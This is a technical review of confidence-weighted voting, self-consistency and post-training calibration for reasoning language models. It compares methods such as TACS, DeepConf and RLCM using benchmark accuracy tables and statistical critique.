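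An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Maximizing Prefix-Confidence at Test-Time Efficiently Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Otth, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) had a small mathematics model without long reasoning write 16 openings of 32 tokens each and continue only the most probable one. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 47.3% to 50.1%, but nearly all of the gain came from the three smallest. On one of these, AIME 2024, the gain was 6.7 points, or two questions. On the two largest, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.1% and fell from 73.6% to 73.4%. This is weak evidence that an opening's probability predicts correctness, even in a model whose short solutions may depend more on how they begin.

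A weak early signal can still help when there are many traces to choose from. Ren and colleagues generated many openings of 4,096 tokens, completed only the 30% with the highest self-certainty, and took a plain vote. With a million tokens per question, Qwen3-8B averaged 69.9% on the four competitions, up from 68.2% when all the tokens were spent on complete traces. With 100,000 tokens, enough for only about five complete traces, the method lowered the average from 64.7% to 62.8%.

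### Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling

Zhou and colleagues' method, Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS), uses early confidence to decide how many traces each question gets and late confidence to weight the traces' votes.

For each new trace, TACS averages the logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens and checks whether the average reaches a threshold. It keeps sampling until 32 traces have passed or it has generated 256. Every trace runs to the end, whether or not it passes. The threshold differs by model, from 10.0 for GPT-OSS-20B to 19.0 for Qwen3-8B, and comes from a separate competition, BRUMO 2025.

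If every trace of an easy question passes, sampling ends after 32 traces, and if a quarter pass, it ends after about 128. If only a tenth pass, the method will usually reach the limit of 256 first.

All traces with a readable answer then vote, including those that failed the threshold. TACS ranks them by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens and takes a Borda vote with p = 1.

Zhou and colleagues simulated the method on 1,024 stored traces per question and averaged the results over 128 random orders. The table gives the unweighted mean accuracy over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

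| Traces per question | Plain vote | Rank-weighted by last 500 tokens | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 78.71% | 79.71% | 100% |
| 128 | 78.63% | – | 50% |
| 32 to 256, set by early confidence | 78.44% | 79.54% | 17.6% |
| 32 | 78.27% | – | 12.5% |

In the headline comparison, TACS reaches 79.54% accuracy, 0.83 points higher than a plain vote of 256 traces (78.71%), and uses 82.4% fewer tokens. The token saving comes entirely from generating fewer traces, which lowers accuracy by 0.27 points under a plain vote and 0.17 under the weighted one. The accuracy gain comes from the weighting, which uses no extra tokens and adds about one point whichever way the traces were sampled.

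### How much the early signal saves

The allocation rule adds little over a plain vote of 32 traces, which saves 87.5% of the tokens, more than TACS does, and scores only 0.44 points below the vote of 256. Setting the number of traces by early confidence recovers 0.17 points of that gap but uses 41% more tokens than the 32-trace vote. Interpolating between the votes of 32 and 128 traces suggests that a fixed vote using as many tokens as early allocation would score about 78.4%, practically the same as early allocation's 78.44%.

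One reason is that TACS usually behaves like a fixed vote. The median number of traces is 32 for every model, so in at least half of all runs every trace passed the threshold. Harder questions get more traces, but extra traces cannot correct a plain vote on questions where the most common answer is wrong.

The table doesn't include a weighted vote of 32 traces. If weighting added a point there, as it does in the other two rows, that vote would score about 79.3% with 12.5% of the tokens, within a quarter of a point of TACS. Most of the method's benefit would then come from a small sample and a weighted vote, neither of which requires calibrating an early threshold.

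TACS compares well with the other adaptive methods in the same simulation. The aggressive online version of DeepConf scored 76.89% with the same share of tokens, and the cautious version scored 79.00% with 55.5%. Adaptive-Consistency, which stops when the answer counts are clear, scored 78.65% with 36.3% of the tokens. That share is surprisingly high, because the method drew only 26.1 traces on average, about a tenth of 256. Either its traces were several times longer than usual or the 36.3% figure is too high.

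### Which models gain from the weighting

With 256 traces, weighting by late confidence raised accuracy by 1.0 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and 2.3 for Gemma 4-E4B. Accuracy barely changed for Gemma 4-26B (+0.1) and GPT-OSS-20B (−0.04). The three models with the larger gains are the ones whose logit gap has a within-question AUROC of about 0.65 or more. They also made more errors to begin with. Gemma 4-26B already scored 91.4% with a plain vote, which left few errors to correct.

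To see where confidence changes the result, Ren and colleagues measured each problem's margin, the share of traces with the right answer minus the share with the most common wrong answer. Almost all the gain came from problems with margins close to zero. Beyond 0.2 in either direction (a 60–40 split if there are only two answers), confidence made almost no difference. This fits the earlier estimate that a score of this quality can overturn only a narrow lead under rank weights.

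### Older methods on the same traces

Zhou and colleagues also ran the older methods on the same 256 traces per question, so differences in models, prompts or sampling don't affect the comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 83.41 | 81.40 | 71.32 | 78.71 | – |
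| Most certain trace (self-certainty) | 80.94 | 71.53 | 69.07 | 73.85 | −4.86 |
| Rank-weighted self-certainty, p = 1.2 | 85.78 | 81.58 | 71.53 | 79.63 | +0.92 |
| DeepConf, bottom 10%, keep 10% | 83.77 | 78.10 | 70.66 | 77.51 | −1.20 |
| DeepConf, bottom 10%, keep 90% | 84.16 | 81.44 | 71.35 | 78.98 | +0.27 |
| DeepConf, tail, keep 10% | 86.60 | 79.58 | 71.68 | 79.29 | +0.58 |
| DeepConf, tail, keep 90% | 84.47 | 81.38 | 71.48 | 79.11 | +0.40 |
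| Reasoning-Pruning Consistency | 84.47 | 80.53 | 70.72 | 78.57 | −0.13 |
| Rank-weighted logit gap, last 500 tokens | 85.59 | 81.79 | 71.76 | 79.71 | +1.01 |

Rank-weighted self-certainty, the oldest confidence-weighted vote in the table, comes within 0.08 points of the new one. It scores the whole trace and uses the exponent that Kang and colleagues recommended in 2025. Using late tokens and the logit gap therefore improves the vote very little, even though late tokens are somewhat better at separating correct traces from incorrect ones.

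The strict DeepConf filters are less consistent. Keeping the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence gives the best result on AIME 2024, 3.2 points above majority voting, but falls 1.8 points below it on AIME 2025. Ranking traces by their least confident stretches and keeping the top 10% scores 1.2 points below majority voting on average. Both filters keep only about 26 of the 256 traces, half as many as in DeepConf's original tests.

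*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025), from a different research group, introduces Reasoning-Pruning Consistency. The method fits two overlapping distributions to the trace probabilities, one for high values and one for low, and drops most of the traces that more likely belong to the low group. It then adds up the model's probabilities for the distinct remaining traces that lead to each answer, instead of counting the traces.

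In theory, the sum approaches an answer's true probability much faster than a count does. With an older 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the method raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.82% to 26.11%. But this advantage fades when each trace is extremely improbable, as reasoning traces of many thousands of tokens always are. That may be why the method did not beat a plain vote in the retest.

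### No error bars on the accuracy gains

Zhou and colleagues report question-level uncertainty for their discrimination measures, which they estimate by repeatedly resampling the questions. They report no such estimate for the differences in accuracy, and averaging over 128 random orders of the traces does not provide one.

The gains are small enough for a few questions to matter. Each of the 15 combinations counts equally in the overall average, so if one model answers one AIME question differently, the average changes by 0.22 points. A single AIME question that all five models got right only with the weighted vote would add 1.1 points, more than the entire gain. Over 70% of the improvement from late weighting comes from the 30 questions of AIME 2024, where it averages 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 on each of the other two tests.

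The retest by Ren and colleagues makes it more likely that the gain from rank weighting is real. They used a million tokens per question, or about 50 traces. Averaged over four mathematics competitions, ranking traces by self-certainty over the last 2,048 tokens beat majority voting by 2.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 0.4 points below majority voting for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 points above it for Nemotron.

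The strict filter depended more on the number of traces. With a million tokens, keeping the top 10% of traces by self-certainty improved on majority voting in mathematics by 1.3 and 2.5 points. With 300,000 tokens, enough for about 15 traces, it scored 1.5 and 0.6 points below majority voting because only one or two traces remained after filtering.

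## One model with reasoning on and off: concentrated errors and 280 comparisons

Confidence weights can overturn a wrong answer only when its lead is narrow, so they help least when a model makes the same mistake in most of its traces. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026) examines whether long reasoning makes such repetition more common. Althoubi ran the same models with reasoning on and off, then compared weighted votes with plain ones in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and found no significant gain in any of them. Three earlier studies had found that models often repeat the same wrong answer across traces.

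### When most traces agree on a wrong answer

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error *self-consistent* if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer other errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

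No weighting can correct a self-consistent error, because the right answer is not among the traces. Confidence scores are also worse at detecting these errors than other errors. The table gives AUROCs for separating Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from its right ones on science questions.

| Score | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
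| Hidden-state probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. Its collapse follows from this definition, because the samples behind a self-consistent error all have the same meaning.

Many errors are less extreme, but the right answer is still often missing. Ma and Zhang found that when a 16-trace vote by a reasoning model was wrong, at least one trace had the right answer in only 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%), so even a perfect confidence score would have left most of the wrong votes uncorrected.

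Evidence from outside the traces can help with the rest. In the same study, each model wrote eight Python programs per question. Replacing the voted answer when at least six programs agreed on a different one raised accuracy by 2.6 points and never overturned a correct answer. Applying the same rule with eight more reasoning traces instead of the programs raised accuracy by 0.15 points.

A second model may also avoid the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. But two models that are both wrong may well agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding found that gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance.

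### Agreement without accuracy

Ding's main data came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. They drew 50 answers per question from three GPT-4.1 models on GPQA-Diamond and AIME, 265,000 answers in all. The rank correlation between the majority's share of the answers and whether the majority was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

The largest model, gpt-4.1, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini. In 77% of GPQA-Diamond cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When gpt-4.1-mini was prompted to reason step by step, its majority answer was wrong in 28% of the cases with at least 80% agreement.

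The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and no step-by-step prompting. Each model answered 48% of the questions correctly, while average agreement was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for gpt-4.1-mini.

Some of the agreement comes from the order of the options. Shuffling them lowered majority accuracy from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1, though these estimates are uncertain because they are based on only 48 questions.

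### Questions that voting makes worse

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each GPQA-Diamond question from two small models without long reasoning. A 64-answer vote had lower expected accuracy than a single answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet voting raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

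Both results can be true because the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 10% of its attempts, and most of the other attempts give the same wrong answer. A large vote lowers accuracy on that question from 10% to almost zero. On another question, the model is right half the time and its wrong answers are scattered, so a large vote raises accuracy by almost 50 points. Counting harmed questions gives these two changes equal weight. The count shows that the model's most common answer is often wrong, but not that a user would do better without voting.

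Bahuguna looked for a low-compute way to identify the harmful votes. One rule accepted the most common of eight answers if it had at least 75% of them, and otherwise took a vote over 64 answers. Accuracy was 36.8% and 31.2%, practically the same as always using 64. When at least 75% of Llama's answers agreed, the majority was right only 28.6% of the time.

The model's confidence in its final answer did not help either. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen favoured the option letter it chose over the next-best letter. Even for answers that disagreed with the majority, the odds were typically hundreds of millions to one. Across all questions, right answers passed a high-confidence threshold 5.9 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Among answers to the same question, they passed it 1.4 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's confidence mostly reflected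 which question it was answering, as did the token scores that Zhou and colleagues tested.

### Same weights, two modes

These studies do not show how reasoning affects repeated errors. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would not isolate that effect, because the two usually differ in training, and often in size and tokenizer too. Qwen3 avoids this problem because a setting in its chat template turns long reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi used the same questions, sampling settings and grading in both modes, so any differences between them must come from that setting.

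The experiment isolates the effect of reasoning at length while answering, not the effect of training a model to reason, because both modes share the same post-training. It also doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning at all, since Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 1,674 tokens per question with reasoning mode off, compared with 7,066 with it on.

Bahuguna had also hoped to study reasoning models. Althoubi writes that Bahuguna's provider ignored the reasoning setting, but the latest version of Bahuguna's paper reports that the setting worked and that answers with full reasoning were too long to afford.

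Althoubi counted each mode of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as a separate model. Two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models without long reasoning brought the total to eight. The 1,171 questions came from MATH-500, AIME, AMC (another American mathematics contest), GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Each model generated eight traces per question, for a total of 74,944.

### The collision index

The *collision index* is the chance that two wrong traces of the same question, picked at random, give the same answer. If n traces are wrong and n(a) of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

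C = sum of n(a) · (n(a) − 1) over all wrong answers a, divided by n · (n − 1).

Suppose two of eight traces are right. Of the six wrong ones, three answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 40. The index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5) = 0.27, and 12 beats the right answer by three votes to two. If all six wrong answers were different, the index would be 0 and the right answer would win with two votes. If all six were the same, the index would be 1 and the right answer would lose by six votes to two. Accuracy is 25% in every case, but the result depends on how concentrated the errors are.

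The table gives the average index over questions with at least two wrong traces.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rises with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. Two models from the same family answered the same questions, so the comparisons are not independent. If they were, the probability of all ten rising by chance would be 1 in 1,024.

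The comparison also has a selection problem, because a model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, and they tend to be on harder questions. Qwen3-8B had at least two wrong traces on 25 MATH-500 questions with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions with at least two wrong traces in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons, by a median of 0.124. Althoubi left out the tenth, AMC with the 32B model, because only seven of its questions qualified. It had shown the largest rise before this restriction.

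Most of the matched samples are small. Only three of the nine published confidence intervals exclude zero, and all three are on multiple-choice tests. The case for concentrated errors in mathematics depends on the consistent direction of the results.

Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers in mathematics to 43–65% of the number without it. This is weaker evidence, because a more accurate model produces fewer distinct answers even if its errors are just as scattered. On AIME, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's single-trace accuracy from 19% to 72%, which removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, but the number of distinct answers fell by only half.

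### Fewer questions for a vote to decide

Concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which the concentration matters. If most traces are right, the vote succeeds however the errors are distributed. Althoubi calls the questions with fewer than half of their traces right the *danger zone*. Averaged over the ten comparisons, it shrank from 36.9% of questions without reasoning to 13.6% with it, a factor of 2.7. The factor was about 1.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 6.5 on AMC. The danger zone includes questions with no right trace, so its size overstates how many more questions a better vote could answer correctly.

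Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight traces instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the other four. But the reasoning models made far fewer errors with a single trace, and voting cut errors by 25% in both groups.

That match is imprecise because the gain for each reasoning model was only three to eight questions. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others. The results therefore do not show that reasoning makes voting less useful overall.

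A more direct test uses only questions where at least one but fewer than half of the traces were right. The vote chose the right answer on 9.8% of these questions for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The direction of the difference fits the theory, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Althoubi also proposes that concentrated errors explain why agreement failed as a guide in Bahuguna's experiments. That cannot be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models used long reasoning.

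### The 280 comparisons

Althoubi weighted votes by six signals, one at a time: a probe, token entropy, the log-probability of the answer, trace length, agreement among traces, and hedging words. A seventh method combined all six in a score fitted on MATH-500. Althoubi compared each method with a plain vote across eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 comparisons.

None of the 280 comparisons was significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. Without it, five had a p-value below 0.05, while up to 14 would be expected by chance alone.

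The weighted and plain votes agreed in 64,566 of 65,576 decisions, or 98.5%. In the other 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Ma and Zhang give a simple formula for what such changes are worth:

change in accuracy = share of votes changed × (share of changes that fix an error − share that introduce one).

If the plain vote was right in the remaining 43.7% of cases, the gain is 0.0154 × (0.563 − 0.437), or about 0.2 percentage points.

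Weighting traces by agreement, one of the seven methods, could hardly have changed the outcome of a vote. It gives the most common answer at least as much weight per trace as any other answer, so the most common answer keeps its lead. This method accounts for 40 of the 280 comparisons.

The other comparisons had very little power because the two votes differed on fewer than four questions on average. With 280 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/280, or 0.00018, to be significant. A method that loses no questions would have to win at least 14 to reach that level under a two-sided sign test. On AIME, that would be a gain of almost 16 points. On MATH-500, the plain votes of the four reasoning models got only 15 to 18 questions wrong, so a weighted vote would have had to correct at least 14 of them.

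The lack of significant results is therefore weak evidence against a small gain from weighting. In total, weighting won slightly more of the changed decisions than it lost, about 569 to 441. That split would be very unlikely by chance if the decisions were independent, but they are not, because the same questions and traces appear under several methods.

Althoubi reports an average gain of 0.61 points on the 90 AIME questions and 0.15 points on the 500 MATH-500 questions, and infers that the apparent effect shrinks as the test grows. However, the models also made many more errors on AIME, so a weighted vote had more to correct.

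### A signal that changes direction

The fitted score gives each signal a coefficient, which is positive if a higher value counts in favour of a trace. For Qwen3-8B, the coefficient for the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so high confidence in the final answer counted against a trace only when reasoning was on. For Qwen3-32B, the coefficient was negative in both modes, at −0.080 without reasoning and −0.379 with it.

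One possible explanation, which Bahuguna also proposes, is that in a long trace, the model settles on an answer well before stating it. The final probability would then reflect how firmly the model had settled on that answer rather than whether the answer was right.

Each coefficient measures what a signal adds once the other five, including agreement, are taken into account, so the reversal does not prove that higher answer confidence on its own predicts a wrong answer. Althoubi fitted the score once per model and gives no error bars. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B was right in 96% of its MATH-500 traces, so a small number of errors determined the sign.

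Zhou and colleagues' results point the other way. When they scored only the tokens of the final answer, using the logit gap, the average within-question AUROC was 0.633. For four of their five models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, confidence in the final answer predicted correctness better than confidence in the reasoning or the closing summary. The two studies used different confidence measures and questions, so they do not directly contradict each other. But a user should check whether a signal rises or falls with correctness in each model before using it as a weight.

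### A fitted score that does not transfer

Combining the signals did not produce a score that generalized better than agreement alone. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, the combined score's AUROC was on average 0.0003 lower. It was lower for five of the eight models, with differences ranging from −0.039 to +0.030.

A score fitted on one model family still ranked another family's answers fairly well, but it was poorly calibrated. On Olmo 3's answers, a score fitted on Gemma 3 had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.870 for one fitted on Olmo 3 itself. Its calibration error was 0.343 instead of 0.097, which matters when the scores are used as vote weights.

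Liu and colleagues had more success with a score trained and tested on the same benchmark. The score comes from NeuralConf, a small neural network that takes the sequence of token confidences in a trace as input. They trained it on 600 questions from each benchmark, and using its scores gave better results than majority voting with 128 traces per question. It may have worked better because the test questions resembled the training questions, or because a whole sequence contains more information than a few averages.

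### Do larger votes contradict the result?

The null result fits what Fu and colleagues found with 512 traces, where weighting alone barely changed the vote. Their large gains and losses came from strict filtering. Althoubi did not test strict filtering, which would leave only one of the eight traces.

Zhou and colleagues did find gains of up to 1.7 points from rank weighting alone for the two Qwen3 models that Althoubi also tested. A 1.7-point gain is one or two questions on Althoubi's AIME set, three or four on GPQA-Diamond and eight or nine on MATH-500, all well below the 14 needed for significance.

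The choice of score may matter more than the number of traces. Althoubi's signals included token entropy but not self-certainty or the logit gap. In Zhou and colleagues' within-question test, token entropy was no better than guessing for either Qwen3 model. Taubenfeld and colleagues found, on a much larger set of questions, that weighting by P(True) can improve votes over only a few traces.

Detecting a one-point gain would take more questions than any of Althoubi's five benchmarks contains. Suppose a weighted vote corrects 2% of answers and changes 1% from right to wrong. A single comparison, with no correction for multiple tests, would then need about 2,400 questions for an 80% chance of a significant result.

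## Three training rewards compared: overconfidence after post-training

Post-training can make a model confident in wrong traces because the usual reward depends only on the final answer. Post-training can affect token confidence differently from stated confidence, which is the rating a model writes when asked.

### What a correctness-only reward leaves out

In GRPO, the model writes a group of traces for each training question, and each trace i earns a reward R(i) that is high if its answer is right and low if it is wrong. Training then makes each trace more or less probable according to its advantage,

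A(i) = (R(i) − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group.

If five of six traces are correct, each correct trace gets an advantage of +0.45 and the wrong one gets −2.24. If all six are wrong, every advantage is zero, so training on that question doesn't correct the model, even if it was certain of each answer.

Confidence does not appear in the formula. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that such a reward does not penalize miscalibration at any level of confidence. In *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) argue that treating all wrong traces in a group alike lets some faulty reasoning keep a large share of the probability because earlier training happened to strengthen it. They propose a larger penalty for wrong traces that have become more probable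 since training began. Dividing by the standard deviation may also contribute to overconfidence. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), Bereket and Leskovec found that removing this step reduces it.

Repeated reinforcement also makes a model's outputs less diverse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that on GSM8K, the reinforcement learning stage of an instruction-following model removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The paper attributes this to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct strategy. That helps when the model makes a single attempt, but it leaves fewer alternatives on questions where the dominant strategy fails.

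Some of this loss is avoidable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) combined a base model with its trained version, using the trained model's choices at only some steps. With Qwen3-4B, the combination scored 18.98% with one attempt, compared with 19.77% for the trained model alone, but it kept more diversity and was more likely to produce at least one right answer in 256 attempts.

### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

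The best-known early evidence of overconfidence after post-training is a pair of calibration curves in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which compare the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report for the finding that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. GPT-4's post-training used human preferences, so the curves do not test the effect of a correctness reward.

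*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports the effects of training Qwen3-8B with GRPO while its long reasoning mode was off. On AIME 2024, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance of its confidence scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. With scores this close to 1 and to each other, a confidence-weighted vote would be almost identical to an unweighted one.

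### Stated confidence after training

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a correctness-only reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The calibration error of the trained model's stated confidence was 0.37, equal to its error rate, as it would be if the model always claimed 100% confidence. The AUROC was 0.50, so the confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

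*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked four commercial reasoning models for their confidence and often got ratings above 85% on wrong answers. It also varied how long two of the models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could reason. On average, longer reasoning improved accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5.

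The pattern reversed on questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning length. On these questions, calibration error rose with more reasoning, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy here is zero by definition, so calibration error equals average stated confidence, and the increases mean that the models stated more confidence in wrong answers.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests one reason ratings are poor evidence of correctness, which is that they more closely track whether a model will commit to its answer. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without long reasoning, numerical ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.20 in AUROC.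 For the calibrated probability of the chosen option, the median gap between the two was 0.02. The probabilities also predicted correctness better than the ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

The stated confidence of four reasoning models also predicted whether a model would commit to an answer better than whether the answer was correct. These AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so they do not show how well either score would work as a vote weight. But if a model would commit to all of its answers, a rating that mostly reflects willingness to commit is unlikely to favour the correct trace.

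### Token confidence can improve

The evidence on token confidence is more favourable to reinforcement learning. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first learned by GRPO with a correctness-only reward, the second by imitating a stronger model's correct traces, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the stronger model guides each token of the student's own traces. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. The filter keeps the top 10% of traces by mean token confidence.

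| Training | Majority voting (%) | Top 10% (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the instruct model | 46.2 | 46.4 | +0.2 |
| Imitation | 59.8 | 54.4 | −5.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5 | 53.5 | −5.0 |
| GRPO | 57.4 | 62.8 | +5.4 |

The largest part of GRPO's gain comes from AIME 2025, where the filter added 11.4 points, or between three and four questions. The filter also added 3.5 points on MATH-500, and that gain is less likely to be luck because the benchmark has 500 problems. Training with a reward that ignores confidence can therefore leave token confidence useful as a signal, at least for this model.

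Token position also matters. After GRPO, confidence before the first word of reasoning was misleading about difficulty, with an average AUROC of 0.32, and became informative only once a trace had settled on an approach. After distillation, early confidence was useful, but late in the trace wrong answers could have higher confidence than right ones. Using only the informative part of each trace raised the GRPO model's average to 63.5% when the filter kept the top 5%.

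### The three rewards

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared a correctness-only reward with two that include confidence. Each training run started from the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and used the same mathematics problems.

**GRPO** gives a trace +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

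**RLCR** (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) comes from Damani and colleagues. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at the same confidence but only −0.01 at a confidence of 0.1.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Damani and colleagues proved that this works for a bounded penalty but can fail for an unbounded one. A logarithmic penalty, for example, would encourage deliberately wrong answers, because an answer certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states zero confidence,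 while an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average if the model states 50%.

**RLCM** (reinforcement learning with confidence margin) uses a probe instead of a stated rating. During training, the software cuts each trace at several points and makes the model answer immediately, four times at each point. If at least half of the answers are right, the point counts as good, and otherwise as bad. The probe reads the hidden state at each point and predicts the chance of a right answer. The reward is

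The reward R is +1 or −1 for the final answer, plus 0.1 × (average probe score at good points − average probe score at bad points).

If the probe's scores average 0.70 at the good points and 0.35 at the bad ones, a correct trace gets a reward of 1.035. The probe is trained on the forced answers, and the reward trains the model to write traces in which the probe scores good points higher than bad ones.

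The margin compares points within one trace, while voting compares different traces. But an average over no points counts as zero, so a trace with only good points gets a higher reward when its scores are high, and a trace with only bad points gets a higher reward when they are low. This should also widen the gap in scores between right and wrong traces for the same question.

### What happened to the vote

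The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged across benchmarks, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per trace.

| Reward | Confidence score | One trace | Majority | Weighted | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Probe | 62.9 | 71.9 | 72.3 | +0.4 |
| RLCR | Stated | 58.9 | 68.3 | 67.5 | −0.8 |
| RLCM | Probe | 62.7 | 73.3 | 74.8 | +1.5 |

RLCM gains most from weighting, but the three models differ in more than their reward. RLCR's weights are stated ratings, while the other two use probes, so its loss could come from the kind of score rather than the reward. RLCM's probe was also trained alongside the model for 600 steps, whereas GRPO's was trained afterwards on traces from only 80 problems. Wang and colleagues did not test token confidence as a weight for any of the three models.

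Breaking ties may explain part of the gains. Each vote used only four traces per question, except on AIME, which had 32. Majority voting settled ties at random, so even a weak confidence score can improve on it. The paper gives no error bars for the changes, and 1.4 points of RLCM's final 2.5-point lead over GRPO were already present under majority voting.

Wang and colleagues attribute RLCR's loss to ratings that take only a few values, mostly near zero. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a similar problem on coding tasks, where models trained with GRPO and RLCR mostly stated the same few ratings for right and wrong answers. Some of the RLCR figures conflict. The average rating in the plotted distribution is 0.23, below the model's accuracy on every benchmark, yet in the main results all of its calibration error is counted as overconfidence.

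Damani and colleagues had found the opposite effect on voting. With their HotpotQA-trained model, weighting by stated confidence beat majority voting on average across seven datasets. They began with a base model that had no training in long reasoning, and most of their datasets tested factual or everyday knowledge, so both results may be right.

The evidence that GRPO causes general overconfidence is also mixed. In Wang and colleagues' tests on five mathematics benchmarks, GRPO raised the average calibration error from 0.101 to 0.130, but the part due to overconfidence barely changed (from 0.066 to 0.065). The probe became more overconfident on AIME and underconfident on the easier MATH-500.

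An ablation compares the rewards more fairly because every version used the same kind of probe. On AIME 2025, calibration error was 0.317 when a squared penalty like RLCR's applied only to the final answer, 0.171 when it applied throughout the trace, and 0.123 with RLCM. The ablation did not include voting.

### Calibrated scores that cannot change a vote

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On the first, eight traces are right. On the second, three are right, five share one wrong answer and two share another. Scoring every trace 0.8 on the first question and 0.3 on the second is perfectly calibrated, since those are the fractions of traces that are right. On the second question, the weighted totals are 0.9 for the right answer and 1.5 for the leading wrong one, so the vote picks that wrong answer, as it would without weights.

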